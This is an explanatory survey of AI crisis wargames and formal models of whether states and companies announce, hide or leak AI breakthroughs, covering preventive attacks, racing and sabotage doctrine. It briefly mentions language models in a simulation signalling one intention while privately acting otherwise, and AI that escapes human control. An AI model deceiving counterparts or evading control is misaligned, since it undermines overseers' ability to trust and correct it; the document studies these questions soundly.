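# Announcing, hiding and leaking AI breakthroughs in simulated great-power crises

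## What are AI crisis games, and how does news of a breakthrough enter them?

An artificial intelligence (AI) crisis game is a kind of wargame in which people or AI models play governments or companies in an invented crisis over advanced AI. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, trace the method to Prussia in the late 18th century, when two teams of officers fought mock battles on a map. Later designers adapted it to problems without a map, such as diplomacy, cyber operations and competition between firms. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, recommend games for studying rare events and subjects on which evidence is hard to observe. A race between great powers towards very powerful AI fits that description, as does the decision one side faces after a breakthrough about whether to let its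 rivals know.

The prize in most of these games is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, though the games use several definitions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report on exercises at the US research organisation RAND, contrasts definitions that require human-level performance at every intellectual task with others based on how quickly a system could become superhuman. In *Intelligence Rising*, a game from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, the prize is "radically transformative" AI, which the centre defines as AI that causes practically irreversible change across most of life and society. Whether a company's claim to have built AGI is true can therefore depend on the definition.

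Rivals fear AGI mainly because it might bring a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on everyone else. If the side in second place (the runner-up) expects the side ahead (the leader) to pull away for good, it may consider a preventive attack, by cyber or military means, to stop the leader before it grows too strong. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), states have historically resorted to preventive war out of this fear, but there are reasons to doubt that they would do so over AI. Policymakers who lack concrete evidence may dismiss the danger as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not work, and bombing the other side's data centres would be very risky because the two leading countries, China and the United States, both have nuclear weapons. A public demonstration would weaken the first of these reasons by giving policymakers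 concrete evidence.

### Three formats

In a race game, competing teams play governments and companies, and a facilitator decides the results of their actions. The main example is Intelligence Rising. Shahar Avin conceived it after taking part in a three-person AI role-play in 2017 that, by CSER's account, "did not end well". A session usually takes about four hours and has four to twelve players. Each round represents two years.

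Avin and colleagues ran the early versions with hardly any rules. Players chose their own roles and did whatever they could think of, and the outcome depended on the facilitator's view of how the world works. The designers then built a version for eight players, with fixed roles in the Chinese and US governments, Tencent and Alphabet. Teams work through a technology tree and assign a limited pool of researchers to projects, either publicly or privately. Two of the questions behind this design are what leads a team to hide or publish a project, and how rivals respond when they suspect hidden work.

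*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a briefing for players, explains how teams win and lose. A team wins if it safely develops AGI or a comparable technology, or if one of its four powers (hard, soft, cyber or budget) stays three points above the next highest score for a full turn, a rough numerical measure of decisive advantage. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if someone builds a transformative technology without enough safety work.

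In RAND's "Day After" exercises, all ten to sixteen participants play members of a committee of the US National Security Council, which advises the president. A facilitator chairs the meeting as National Security Advisor. Over two hours, an expert briefs them twice on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. After each briefing, they argue about what is going on and what to recommend, while notetakers record the discussion. No team plays the rival, and the designers write both briefings in advance, so the second briefing can't include Beijing's reply to a threat made after the first. Participants don't need to prepare, which makes the format easy to repeat. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports running hundreds of simulations in total.

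The third format replaces the human players with language models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal of their intentions and a private action, which did not have to match the signal. The program sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident. Payne's crises are about alliances, resources and fear of a first strike rather than AI breakthroughs, but they are relevant to disclosure because they record how models respond to differences between what a rival says and what it does.

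Other simulations are closer to an AI race but much simpler. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), models run competing AI companies. Each round, a company chooses safe development, worth 1 unit of progress, or unsafe development, worth 1.5. The company ahead when the race ends wins a prize of 100 but may then lose all its earnings, and this risk rises with the share of rounds it played unsafely. Every company sees the state of the race, so none can hide a breakthrough. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), two or three models choose each period between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ends the game. In some versions, the models can post messages on a public channel.

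### One invented turn

Under the briefing's rules for Intelligence Rising, each team takes two actions per round, at least one of them in public, and assigns its researchers. The facilitator then rolls six-sided dice, and a five or a six counts as a success.

For its public action, the US team announces a large national research programme to the whole table. For its secret action, it tells only the facilitator that it wants to hack Tencent's laboratory. China's team publicly proposes talks on AI safety, while Alphabet's team quietly puts three researchers on a prototype of AGI.

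The facilitator rolls three dice for Alphabet, one for each researcher. If a single success is enough, the project's chance of success is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 per cent. One die shows a six, so the facilitator takes Alphabet's players aside and tells them that the prototype works. The roll for the American hack is a two, and the facilitator rules that it failed. The facilitator also decides, without rolling, that Chinese security officers traced the hack to Washington.

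All the teams then hear an update on the state of the world, which covers the research programme, the proposed talks and the traced hack, but not the prototype. China's players know that the Americans are spying and may wonder what prompted it. Alphabet's players can announce their result next round, take it privately to the US team, or keep quiet. The facilitator could also take that decision away from them by ruling that two engineers have talked to a newspaper. Avin and colleagues describe a game with a similar leak. Its final update, set in 2035, reported that several sources had confirmed the existence of AGI to the *New York Times*, with widely varying confidence that the system was safe.

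### How the news gets out

A disclosure is a deliberate statement or demonstration that tells outsiders about an AI capability. Concealment means keeping the capability, or the work on it, hidden from rivals. A leak is the release of hidden information without the consent of those in charge of it. News of a breakthrough can reach a rival by six routes:

- A government announces it.
- A company announces it, with or without its government's approval.
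- The government or the company demonstrates the system, so that outsiders can judge its performance for themselves.
- The rival's spies discover it.
- An insider leaks it.
- The rival exposes it, by publishing what its spies or analysts have found.

The side that made the breakthrough chooses the timing and wording if it announces or demonstrates it, but loses that choice if the news gets out through spying, a leak or exposure. One route can also lead to another, as when a government learns of a leak and rushes out an announcement to get its own version heard.

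Whether players chose to release the news greatly affects what can be learned from a game. In a race game, a team can publish a result or keep it secret, but in RAND's exercises the designers wrote the disclosure into the scenario and players can only react to it. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), another report in the RAND series, describes a clear example, the Two Moonshots scenario. Participants first heard from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading US company had crossed a threshold that it claimed was AGI, and wanted government support. Six groups went through the scenario. Their discussions are evidence about how people react to such news, but not about whether Chinese leaders would have announced the programme or whether the company would have gone to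 Washington. Since every group received the news, there is also no comparison group.

Letting teams choose whether to disclose a breakthrough has a different weakness, because teams that announce probably differ from teams that hide. They may be further ahead or more trusting, or they may have a facilitator who tends to reward openness. If rivals stay calmer after an announcement than after discovering a secret, some of these differences may be the cause.

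Some cases are hard to classify as either scripted news or a player's choice. A facilitator may decide mid-game that engineers have talked to the press. Nobody wrote that leak in advance, but no player chose it either, so as evidence it is closer to scripted news. In Payne's simulation, the models choose what to signal and can lie, but they have to signal something every turn.

### What games can and cannot show

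People who run these exercises disagree about how much they can predict. RAND's Rich Girven says the aim is "not prediction but preparedness", and an essay in War on the Rocks warns against expecting statistically significant forecasts from any wargame. Avin and colleagues are more hopeful, citing work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who found that people who acted out a conflict together predicted the real decisions much better than people who only imagined themselves in the other side's position. Those predictions could be checked against real outcomes, which don't exist for a great-power crisis over AGI, so nobody knows how far the result carries over. It seems safer to treat a game as showing that informed people can talk themselves into some course of action, and why, than as showing how often governments would take it.

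One reason is the small number of runs. Smith and colleagues report on four runs of their scenario and Predd and colleagues on six. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of a scenario about an AI-generated virus, with 119 participants. If each group had only a 61 per cent chance of responding to the news in a particular way, all six groups in a scenario would still respond that way about one time in twenty. A split of four to two is almost no evidence of which response is more common.

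The runs also differ in ways that nobody controls. One group that Smith and colleagues observed consisted of eleven current or former US officials. Another had one official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior. The RAND team also made small changes to the scenario between runs.

The facilitator can also affect how a race game turns out. A Lawfare article warns that designers who rule on outcomes can steer a game towards the result a sponsor wants. They may do this unintentionally. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes an Intelligence Rising session in Paris at which the US team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The moderator may well be right, but the game is not evidence that the export ban would make an invasion more likely, because the moderator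 supplied that link.

According to League and Dawson (2026) in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, games also give players a "strong bias toward action" that has no counterpart in reality. This could distort the evidence on secrecy in particular, because keeping quiet about a result hardly feels like a move, and the rules of Intelligence Rising require every team to take a public action each round. Players have nothing real at stake either, since ordering a strike on a data centre will not lose them an election or a city.

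The goals that designers set may matter as much as the news. League and Dawson had AI models play two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. The models found a way out of the crisis, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the designers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot isolate the cause, but the result is a reason for caution about any game with victory conditions, including Intelligence Rising with its three-point lead.

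AI models make it cheap to run a game hundreds of times, but the extra runs add less evidence than one might hope. League and Dawson point out that every copy of a model has the same biases, and a thousand runs will only measure the biased answer more precisely. Pham and colleagues found a more basic problem when they tested whether models understood the race they were playing. Models could recall the rules well but still track the state of the race and calculate expected payoffs poorly. Changing the answer format could also change their later choices, even when the rules stayed the same. So a model that attacks after a rival's announcement may be responding to it, or may just have lost track of who was ahead.

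## Why might announcing a breakthrough calm a rival, and why might it provoke one?

Most theories about disclosure start from a puzzle about war. Fighting kills people and costs money, so two governments that agreed on who would win should both prefer a settlement that reflects the likely result. "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, gives two main reasons why they may fight anyway. The first is private information. Each government knows more about its own strength and resolve than its opponent does, and it may gain by bluffing, so both can enter a war expecting to win. The second is that a government may be unable to commit to a settlement. A country that is growing stronger can promise not to exploit its strength later, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is strong enough, so its rival may prefer to fight now, while the rival still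 has a chance of winning.

Disclosing a breakthrough can solve the problem of private information but make the problem of commitment worse. Suppose a US laboratory has an AI system that can shut down an opponent's air defences, and Beijing doesn't know. China might start a confrontation it would lose, and a demonstration could prevent that. But the demonstration would also show Chinese leaders how fast American AI is improving. They might conclude that next year's system could disable their nuclear forces as well. Washington could promise never to use it that way, but Beijing couldn't enforce the promise.

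Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, doubt that the usual model of states bargaining over how to divide a benefit fits a race for a technology like AI, because the winner's reward may be enormous and arrive suddenly. If they are right, better information about the current balance of power may do little to calm a rival that is worried about how the balance will change.

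### When a rival attacks

A small calculation shows how these effects compete. Suppose the leader may or may not have a decisive advantage, and its rival must choose between attacking now and waiting. The rival gets A if it attacks. If it waits, it gets S when the leader has no decisive advantage and L when the leader has one. S is larger than A, and A is larger than L, so the rival would want to attack only a leader that could dominate it. Let q be the probability that the rival gives to a decisive advantage. Waiting is then worth (1 − q)S + qL on average, and attacking is better when

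q > (S − A) / (S − L).

Suppose S = 50, A = 30 and L = 0, so the threshold is 20/50, or 0.4. A rival that believes q is 0.2 expects 40 from waiting and 30 from attacking, so it waits. If the leader then announces a breakthrough that raises the rival's estimate of q to 0.7, the rival expects only 15 from waiting and still 30 from attacking, so it attacks.

The result can change if the leader also promises to share the benefits of its AI and to leave the rival's government alone. If the rival believes this, L might rise from 0 to 25, which raises the threshold to 20/25, or 0.8. The rival still thinks the leader probably has a decisive advantage, but waiting is now worth 32.5, so it doesn't attack. If a broken promise would put the rival back at L = 0, though, it will wait only if it thinks the leader is at least 86 per cent likely to keep its word.

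Promises are easier to believe when breaking them would hurt the side that made them, whether at home or abroad. *The IAEA Solution* models competition over risky technologies. In its model, the side that is behind gives up one kind of technology, and in return the leader keeps sharing other discoveries. Under some conditions, both sides do better by keeping this pact, so it needs no outside enforcement.

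The leader can also reduce A, the value of attacking. If A falls from 30 to 10, the threshold again rises to 0.8, with no need for trust. Karl Mueller lists ways to do this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. The leader can defend its data centres, hide them, make them harder to damage or build spare ones. But Mueller points out that secrecy conflicts with reassurance, since openness reduces a rival's suspicions but also helps it find targets. If an inspection tour raised A from 30 to 40, the threshold would drop to 0.2, and the tour would have to calm the rival a great deal to compensate.

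Nuclear weapons affect both L and A. In the same collection, Fearon argues that AGI would give its owner only limited power to coerce a nuclear-armed country, which could answer a threat to its vital interests by threatening nuclear use. This makes L less terrible than talk of world domination suggests. Fear of nuclear retaliation also makes attacking the leader less attractive, which lowers A. If A falls below L, the rival prefers to wait, whatever it believes about the leader's AI.

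These values are the rival's own estimates and may be far from the truth. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might not mind the Americans reaching AGI first, if they expected to copy it and put it to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. An American announcement would then lead China to spy more rather than attack. But governments can also be too pessimistic. Mueller's example of strategic desperation is Japan in 1941, which launched a disastrous war because its leaders thought the alternative was worse.

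### When silence alarms

A leader that doesn't want to provoke anyone may say nothing, but this works only if the rival reads nothing into the silence. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 0.2 chance of a breakthrough and assumes that any breakthrough would bring a decisive advantage. Suppose also that three quarters of sides without a breakthrough prove it, for example by opening their data centres to inspectors, while a side with one always keeps quiet because it has nothing reassuring to show. Silence then raises the rival's estimate of the chance of a breakthrough from 0.2 to 0.5.

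Out of 100 sides in this position, 20 have a breakthrough and stay silent. Of the other 80, 60 prove that they have none and 20 stay silent anyway, perhaps to protect trade secrets. Half of the 40 silent sides have a breakthrough, so a rival facing a silent side should raise q, the probability that the other side has one, from 0.2 to 0.5. That is above the threshold of 0.4, so the rival attacks, and half of these attacks hit a side that has no breakthrough.

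Silence is more alarming when sides without a breakthrough usually prove that they have none. If only half of them did so, silence would raise q to 0.33, and the rival would wait. If none did, the rival would learn nothing from silence. In this example, silence becomes dangerous once more than about 62 per cent of them provide proof. A custom of openness therefore clears most innocent sides, but it increases suspicion of those that refuse.

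AI developers probably couldn't prove such a thing today. Kreps, a political scientist, points out that AI has no equivalent of missile counts, because progress lies in data, code and private computing clusters that outsiders can't easily assess. Governments may also stay quiet for reasons unrelated to a breakthrough. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe earlier models in which states keep their capabilities private to get better terms in negotiations, even when this raises the risk of war. Weak states have the most to gain from this, since openness would reveal their weakness. A rival that understood this would read less into silence than the example suggests.

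### Racing instead of attacking

A rival that learns of a breakthrough may leave the leader alone and try to catch up by cutting back on safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this choice in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, set at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so choosing more safety makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so when e = 1 a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

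Armstrong and colleagues worked out how much risk the teams would take under three conditions: when no team knows any capability, even its own; when each knows only its own; and when everyone knows everything. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
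| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Comparing the last two columns matters most for disclosure, because a company or government usually knows roughly how good its own AI is and has to decide whether to tell others. When enmity is high, telling them makes a disaster more likely or leaves the risk unchanged. When enmity is lower and cutting corners counts for a lot compared with capability, telling them can make everyone safer.

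The reason is that the leader takes more risk when the race is close. Suppose it is ahead by a gap Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to the runner-up, where e is enmity. The runner-up is indifferent when s = Δ/e, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster. When capabilities are private, a team can't tell how close its rival is, and only teams that know they are weak take large risks.

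Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead included luck in their model of two states. The higher a number m, which they call decisiveness, the less luck matters. A state that is 0.5 ahead wins about 62 per cent of the time if m is 1, and more than 99 per cent if m is 10.

One study found that revealing capabilities has two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close drop their precautions to win. The second effect is stronger only when decisiveness is high. Otherwise, public information is safer than private information. The study also gives a historical example of uncertainty driving a race. The US government didn't know how far Germany had got with an atomic bomb, so it put speed ahead of safety. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing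 for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail.

Whether openness is dangerous in an AI race therefore depends partly on how predictable AI research is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology improves on an existing one. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the Kreps and colleagues collection, describes AI in roughly those terms. He says developers have a working recipe, training large neural networks on more data with more computing power, and plenty of room to take it further. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects developers will need new methods to reach AI far beyond human ability, which would leave more to luck. If Brundage is right, announcing a small lead could be a serious mistake.

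In both models, the only danger is an accident with the technology, and the states can neither attack each other nor choose what to reveal. A government deciding whether to announce a breakthrough would have to weigh the risk of a more reckless race against the risk of an attack, and an announcement can lower one while raising the other. News of a very large lead might persuade a rival to give up the race but also convince it that the leader is about to dominate it.

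### Revealing secret weapons

Research on secret weapons gives more support to the idea that disclosure can calm a crisis. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a 2024 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu used a formal model of two rival states to examine when revealing a hidden capability makes sense. A much stronger state whose opponent underestimates it can reveal the weapon instead of making a more dangerous show of force, such as sending aircraft carriers. Between equals, revealing it can restrain a rival that is taking reckless risks, perhaps because its leaders feel they are already losing. The third case is a state that wants to look strong again after its forces have done badly in another war. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu expect Russia to do this after its losses in Ukraine.

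Revealing a weapon works only if the other side notices it and revises its estimates, so Jensen and colleagues recommend combining the disclosure with diplomacy. They also warn that a state that reveals a weapon too early gives its rival a chance to copy it or find a defence, while one that waits too long loses the benefit of showing it. As they summarise it, Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long's article "Conceal or Reveal?" argues that revealing a capability makes more sense the less unique it is and the harder it is to counter. By that standard, most AI breakthroughs are poor candidates for revealing, because a breakthrough is unique by definition until someone copies it, and knowing that a method works may help a rival reproduce it.

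A weapon ready for use makes attacking its owner less attractive, so it lowers A. A research breakthrough that the leader hasn't yet turned into weapons or defences raises q but leaves A unchanged. Mueller assumes that major economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely. During those years, a rival could see the danger coming and still be able to strike.

In a model by Bas and Coe that Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise, a strong state receives unreliable information about a weaker state's progress towards a new weapon. The estimated time until the weapon is ready predicts preventive war better than the existence of the programme does. An announcement with a deadline, like the 12-month Chinese programme in RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, gives a rival such an estimate. The comparison is imperfect because the potential attacker in the model is the stronger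 state, whereas in an AI race it may be the side that is falling behind.

### Is ambiguity the danger?

Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, in a long period when nobody knows what their rivals can do. Governments that can't tell whether a new capability is defensive tend to assume the worst and respond in kind, and some may decide it's safer to strike early. Kreps compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply uncertain about each other. Kreps thinks it would be safer to develop AGI quickly and visibly.

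The argument relies on what Kreps calls a moderate level of transparency. Governments and leading companies could see test results, the size of training runs or similar signs of progress, but not each other's code or data. Kreps admits that a state might refuse to take part. If only one side shares this information, that side may lose out, and China might decide that secrecy gives it an advantage.

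The threshold rule suggests that Kreps is right about rivals that are already frightened but not about complacent ones. Suppose disclosure reveals the whole truth. A rival that starts with q at 0.5, above the threshold of 0.4, will attack if it learns nothing more. If it learns the truth, it attacks only in the half of cases where the leader really has a decisive advantage. But a rival that starts with q at 0.2 would wait if it learned nothing more, and full disclosure leads it to attack in the one case in five where the leader has that advantage. The leader is therefore better off keeping the second rival uncertain.

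In the same collection, Brundage objects to speed. Competition already tempts companies to cut corners on safety, and outside testers now often get between a few days and a few weeks with a new model, whereas companies used to hold some models back for many months. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Faster progress would shorten the ambiguous period but also leave governments less time to agree on what to show each other.

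### Threats of sabotage

Some strategists want to use the fear of attack to keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their version mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that any state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project. Those rivals might begin by spying on the project and secretly sabotaging its training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. The threat of this response should deter states from trying.

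Deterrence under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) needs visible progress. A rival must be able to tell a bid for dominance from a data centre that runs consumer chatbots, or it may sabotage the wrong target. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. AI systems might eventually carry these out and report only whether a site complies, without revealing its code. They also want both sides to agree not to fortify their largest data centres, because rumours alone could make a rival fear a bid for dominance. Under MAIM, announcing a breakthrough without allowing inspections could therefore provoke the attack that the system is meant to prevent.

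Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) replied to the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. As Mazarr later summarised their case, the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The two countries' intelligence about each other's progress would also be too poor to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to strike. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, and the outcome could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

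Hendrycks and colleagues think that missile strikes would probably be unnecessary, since hackers and insiders could do enough damage. That partly answers the objection about targets, but the objection about intelligence is harder to answer. MAIM keeps the peace only if q is high when a rival is truly close to dominance and low otherwise. If estimates are noisy, some attacks will hit projects that posed no such threat.

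Mazarr proposes instead that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI, while making their own systems hard to destroy. Mazarr argues that Cold War stability came from each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, not from a standing threat to strike first. Mazarr also expects advanced AI to arrive through many small steps, faster in some fields than in others, so no single announcement would mark the moment when a rival had lost. One weakness of the plan, which Mazarr partly concedes, is that the two countries don't trust each other enough for promises to settle the matter. The plan also includes hiding and dispersing AI facilities, which would make it harder for either side to show that it has nothing threatening.

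*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side has a reason to act against the other even though both would gain from cooperating. Cooperation brings the most economic growth, but both countries end up choosing sabotage. MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage to stop a race, but in Root's model both countries carry it out. The possibility of "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes makes the situation even less stable. Conditions for cooperation may appear when Root adds dangers to both countries, such as misuse of AI or AI that escapes human control.

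### Will anyone believe it?

A breakthrough can provoke an attack only if a rival takes it seriously. RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* finds that the likelihood of a preventive attack depends on what political leaders believe. The newsletter Import AI concluded from this that informing policymakers thoroughly about powerful AI might make war more likely, even though keeping them in the dark sounds irresponsible.

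A working-paper version of Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* considers two motives for preventive war. A state might fight to deny a rival the advantages of AGI, or to secure them for itself. The second motive gives a rival that hears of a breakthrough another reason to worry, because the state announcing it may be about to attack.

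Mueller advises a leader with a nervous rival not to exaggerate what AGI could do militarily. The US government might struggle to follow this advice even if it wanted to, because AI companies attract much more attention and have strong reasons to make large claims to investors. These exaggerations may also calm rivals, who learn to discount them. For an announcement to raise q from 0.2 to 0.7, a side with a breakthrough must be more than nine times as likely to make it as a side without one. If 90 per cent of sides with a breakthrough and 60 per cent of those without one would make the claim, q rises only to 0.27. A press release is unlikely to meet the nine-to-one threshold, though a public demonstration that nobody could fake might.

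Disbelief may keep policymakers from acting, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also describes a kind of doubt that could lead to war. Nobody can count AI systems the way they count planes or missiles, and tests of their abilities are imprecise, so two governments could draw opposite conclusions from the same announcement about who is stronger. Both might then enter a war expecting to win, which is again the problem of private information.

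According to the paper, an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself at great speed, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. Governments might then risk nuclear war to stop it, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Until governments see something like that, their scepticism may make them less likely to attack, but it may also lead them to underestimate the risk that an AI system escapes human control.

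## What happened when teams could choose between secrecy and publication?

In theory, news of a breakthrough can calm a rival or provoke an attack. The best evidence on how people choose between releasing and hiding such news comes from the simulation game Intelligence Rising. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) presents lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

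Each turn, the two government teams and two company teams negotiate, then commit to their policy actions and research without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator resolves all the choices at once, so a team can't answer a rival's announcement until the next turn, two years later in the game. The designers limited each team to two policy actions to make attention scarce, so an American team that uses both to try to win an election has none left to deal with a rival's laboratory.

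Teams devise their own policy actions, such as proposing a treaty, blockading an island or bribing an engineer. A team's hard power, soft power, cyber power and budget affect whether these actions succeed. A big enough lead in any of these four also wins the game, so building up cyber power moves a team closer to victory as well as making it better at stealing secrets.

At the top level of the technology tree, a team must finish basic research before it can build either of two kinds of radically transformative AI. One is AGI, which in this game means a system that pursues its own goals. The other is comprehensive AI services, a collection of specialised systems with similar combined abilities. Publishing the basic research shows rivals that the final system may be one step away and lets them build on the result, while hiding it preserves the team's lead for as long as the research stays secret.

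The record of what teams did is incomplete. The 43 games took almost 200 hours, but facilitators filled in a form after only 17 of them, describing the main events and rating how strongly themes such as espionage and military threats had featured. In 2024, Alexander Saeri, an author who had not run any of the games, gave the three facilitators their own forms to refresh their memories. For the other 26 games, they relied on memory, sometimes helped by a report they had written for a client. Each facilitator listed recurring patterns independently, and the three then grouped them together. The findings are therefore mostly stated in phrases such as "in most games" rather than as counts.

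### When teams published

When teams made all their research public, the companies almost always raced each other. They recruited researchers, poached them from one another and favoured projects that would speed up later research. They also spent a lot of time persuading governments, including the other side's, that AI safety mattered. But companies aiming for the final system usually ignored safety work until the end, or tried to get governments to share the cost.

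Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no matching figure for games with secret research, so their results don't show that openness caused these races. States also started races by funding companies or taking them over. In the earlier games that Avin and colleagues describe, players nearly always put every resource they could spare into pursuing more advanced technology, even when its value was unclear. If players race regardless of what they know, publication may only have shown them who their rivals were.

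More than one team often built radically transformative AI on the final turn, and publication could also contribute to this. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the example of a breakthrough in basic research that becomes public, after which several companies immediately assign their researchers to the final system. In some games a team had made the breakthrough. In others the facilitator introduced it as an independent discovery, which is closer to scripted news than to a player's choice. The paper groups the two cases together.

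When teams finish together, no single team dominates, but the risk of an accident rises because each team rolls separately for the safety of its system and a single unsafe system leads to a bad ending. Suppose each system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and the rolls are independent. The chance of avoiding an accident is then 80 per cent with one finisher, 64 per cent with two and 51 per cent with three.

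However, a leader that finishes alone may invite an attack. Suppose an attack always ruins the ending and sharing the breakthrough always prevents one. Sharing with one rival is then better for the world if a lone leader would face more than a 20 per cent chance of attack. If sharing brings two rivals to the finish, the threshold rises to 36 per cent. Real rivals would probably copy each other's safety methods, so their systems might fail together, and sharing would then be worthwhile at somewhat lower risks of attack.

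The games give little reason to hope that a team about to deploy the final system will wait until it is sure the system is safe. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered that team a chance to delay. No team delayed because of an imminent safety concern, although many players knew a lot about AI risk.

### When teams hid their work

Most teams criticised unethical behaviour in public while using underhanded methods in private. In one of the paper's examples, Microsoft signs a treaty promising not to advance AI capabilities until all the safety research is complete, then continues advancing them in secret.

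Companies also hid work from their own governments. American companies did this much more often than Chinese ones, whose players typically worked so closely with the Chinese government team that the two acted as one. The two teams often spent most of their turns at the same table, though nobody had told them to. Sometimes the American government wanted the secrecy too. Technology companies often objected to developing autonomous weapons, but in many games they secretly did the research in return for something from the government.

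Hiding a project did not protect it from theft. Theft of trained AI systems, or of the methods behind them, was one of the most common events across all the games. Victims often discovered the theft only near the end, when years of successful work suddenly counted for little. Governments also used older methods, such as bribing a rival company's employees. Late in the game, one bloc often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power. The second bloc could then steal the first's AI advances, even if the victims had combined their defences.

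Secrecy could therefore end much as publication did, with two blocs holding the same technology, though neither had agreed to share it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that the theft might set off cyber or military attacks or push the blocs into negotiations. Sometimes nobody responded, and both blocs went on to roll for safety.

Secret cyber power also seemed to destabilise games more than openly built military power. The facilitators suggest this could be because states inevitably built military power in public but could often build cyber power privately. If they are right, hidden threats are more destabilising because they shock rivals who have had no time to adjust.

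The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy, though. Players seemed to think using cyber power broke fewer norms than using troops, so they may have used it more readily. Teams can also use cyber power to steal an AI system, which they can't easily do with tanks. A fairer test would compare cyber power that teams built openly with cyber power they built in secret.

Secrecy also affected safety research. A team might keep its safety methods private because publishing them would reveal how its AI worked. By the end of a game, some teams could be far ahead of others on safety, and a team that had suddenly caught up on capabilities might have no time to adapt the published methods. Publishing safety methods can help everyone, but only if the methods don't also help a reckless rival build the system sooner. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend considering rules that would require AI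 developers to disclose more, even if only to government officials. Under such rules, companies could hide less from their own governments without necessarily revealing anything to foreign rivals.

### Agreements and secret defections

In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or to develop radically transformative AI together. The facilitator could then secretly ask each party whether it would comply or try to cheat. Cheating was easier if the parties had put little effort into verifying compliance. Usually, at least one team with plenty of research capacity defected.

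That finding could be true even if most parties kept their promises in most games. If four parties each had a 25 per cent chance of cheating, independently of one another, at least one would cheat in 68 per cent of games, so the agreement would usually fail. Asking every team whether it wants to cheat may also give players the idea.

A single act of cheating could wreck an agreement. Even in games where nationalised companies and international agreements had made cooperation easier, deception could sharply reduce global stability and lead to cyber or military conflict. Agreements that teams drafted in a hurry near the end of a game were especially fragile. Teams got the best results when they recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and then signed treaties with strict verification.

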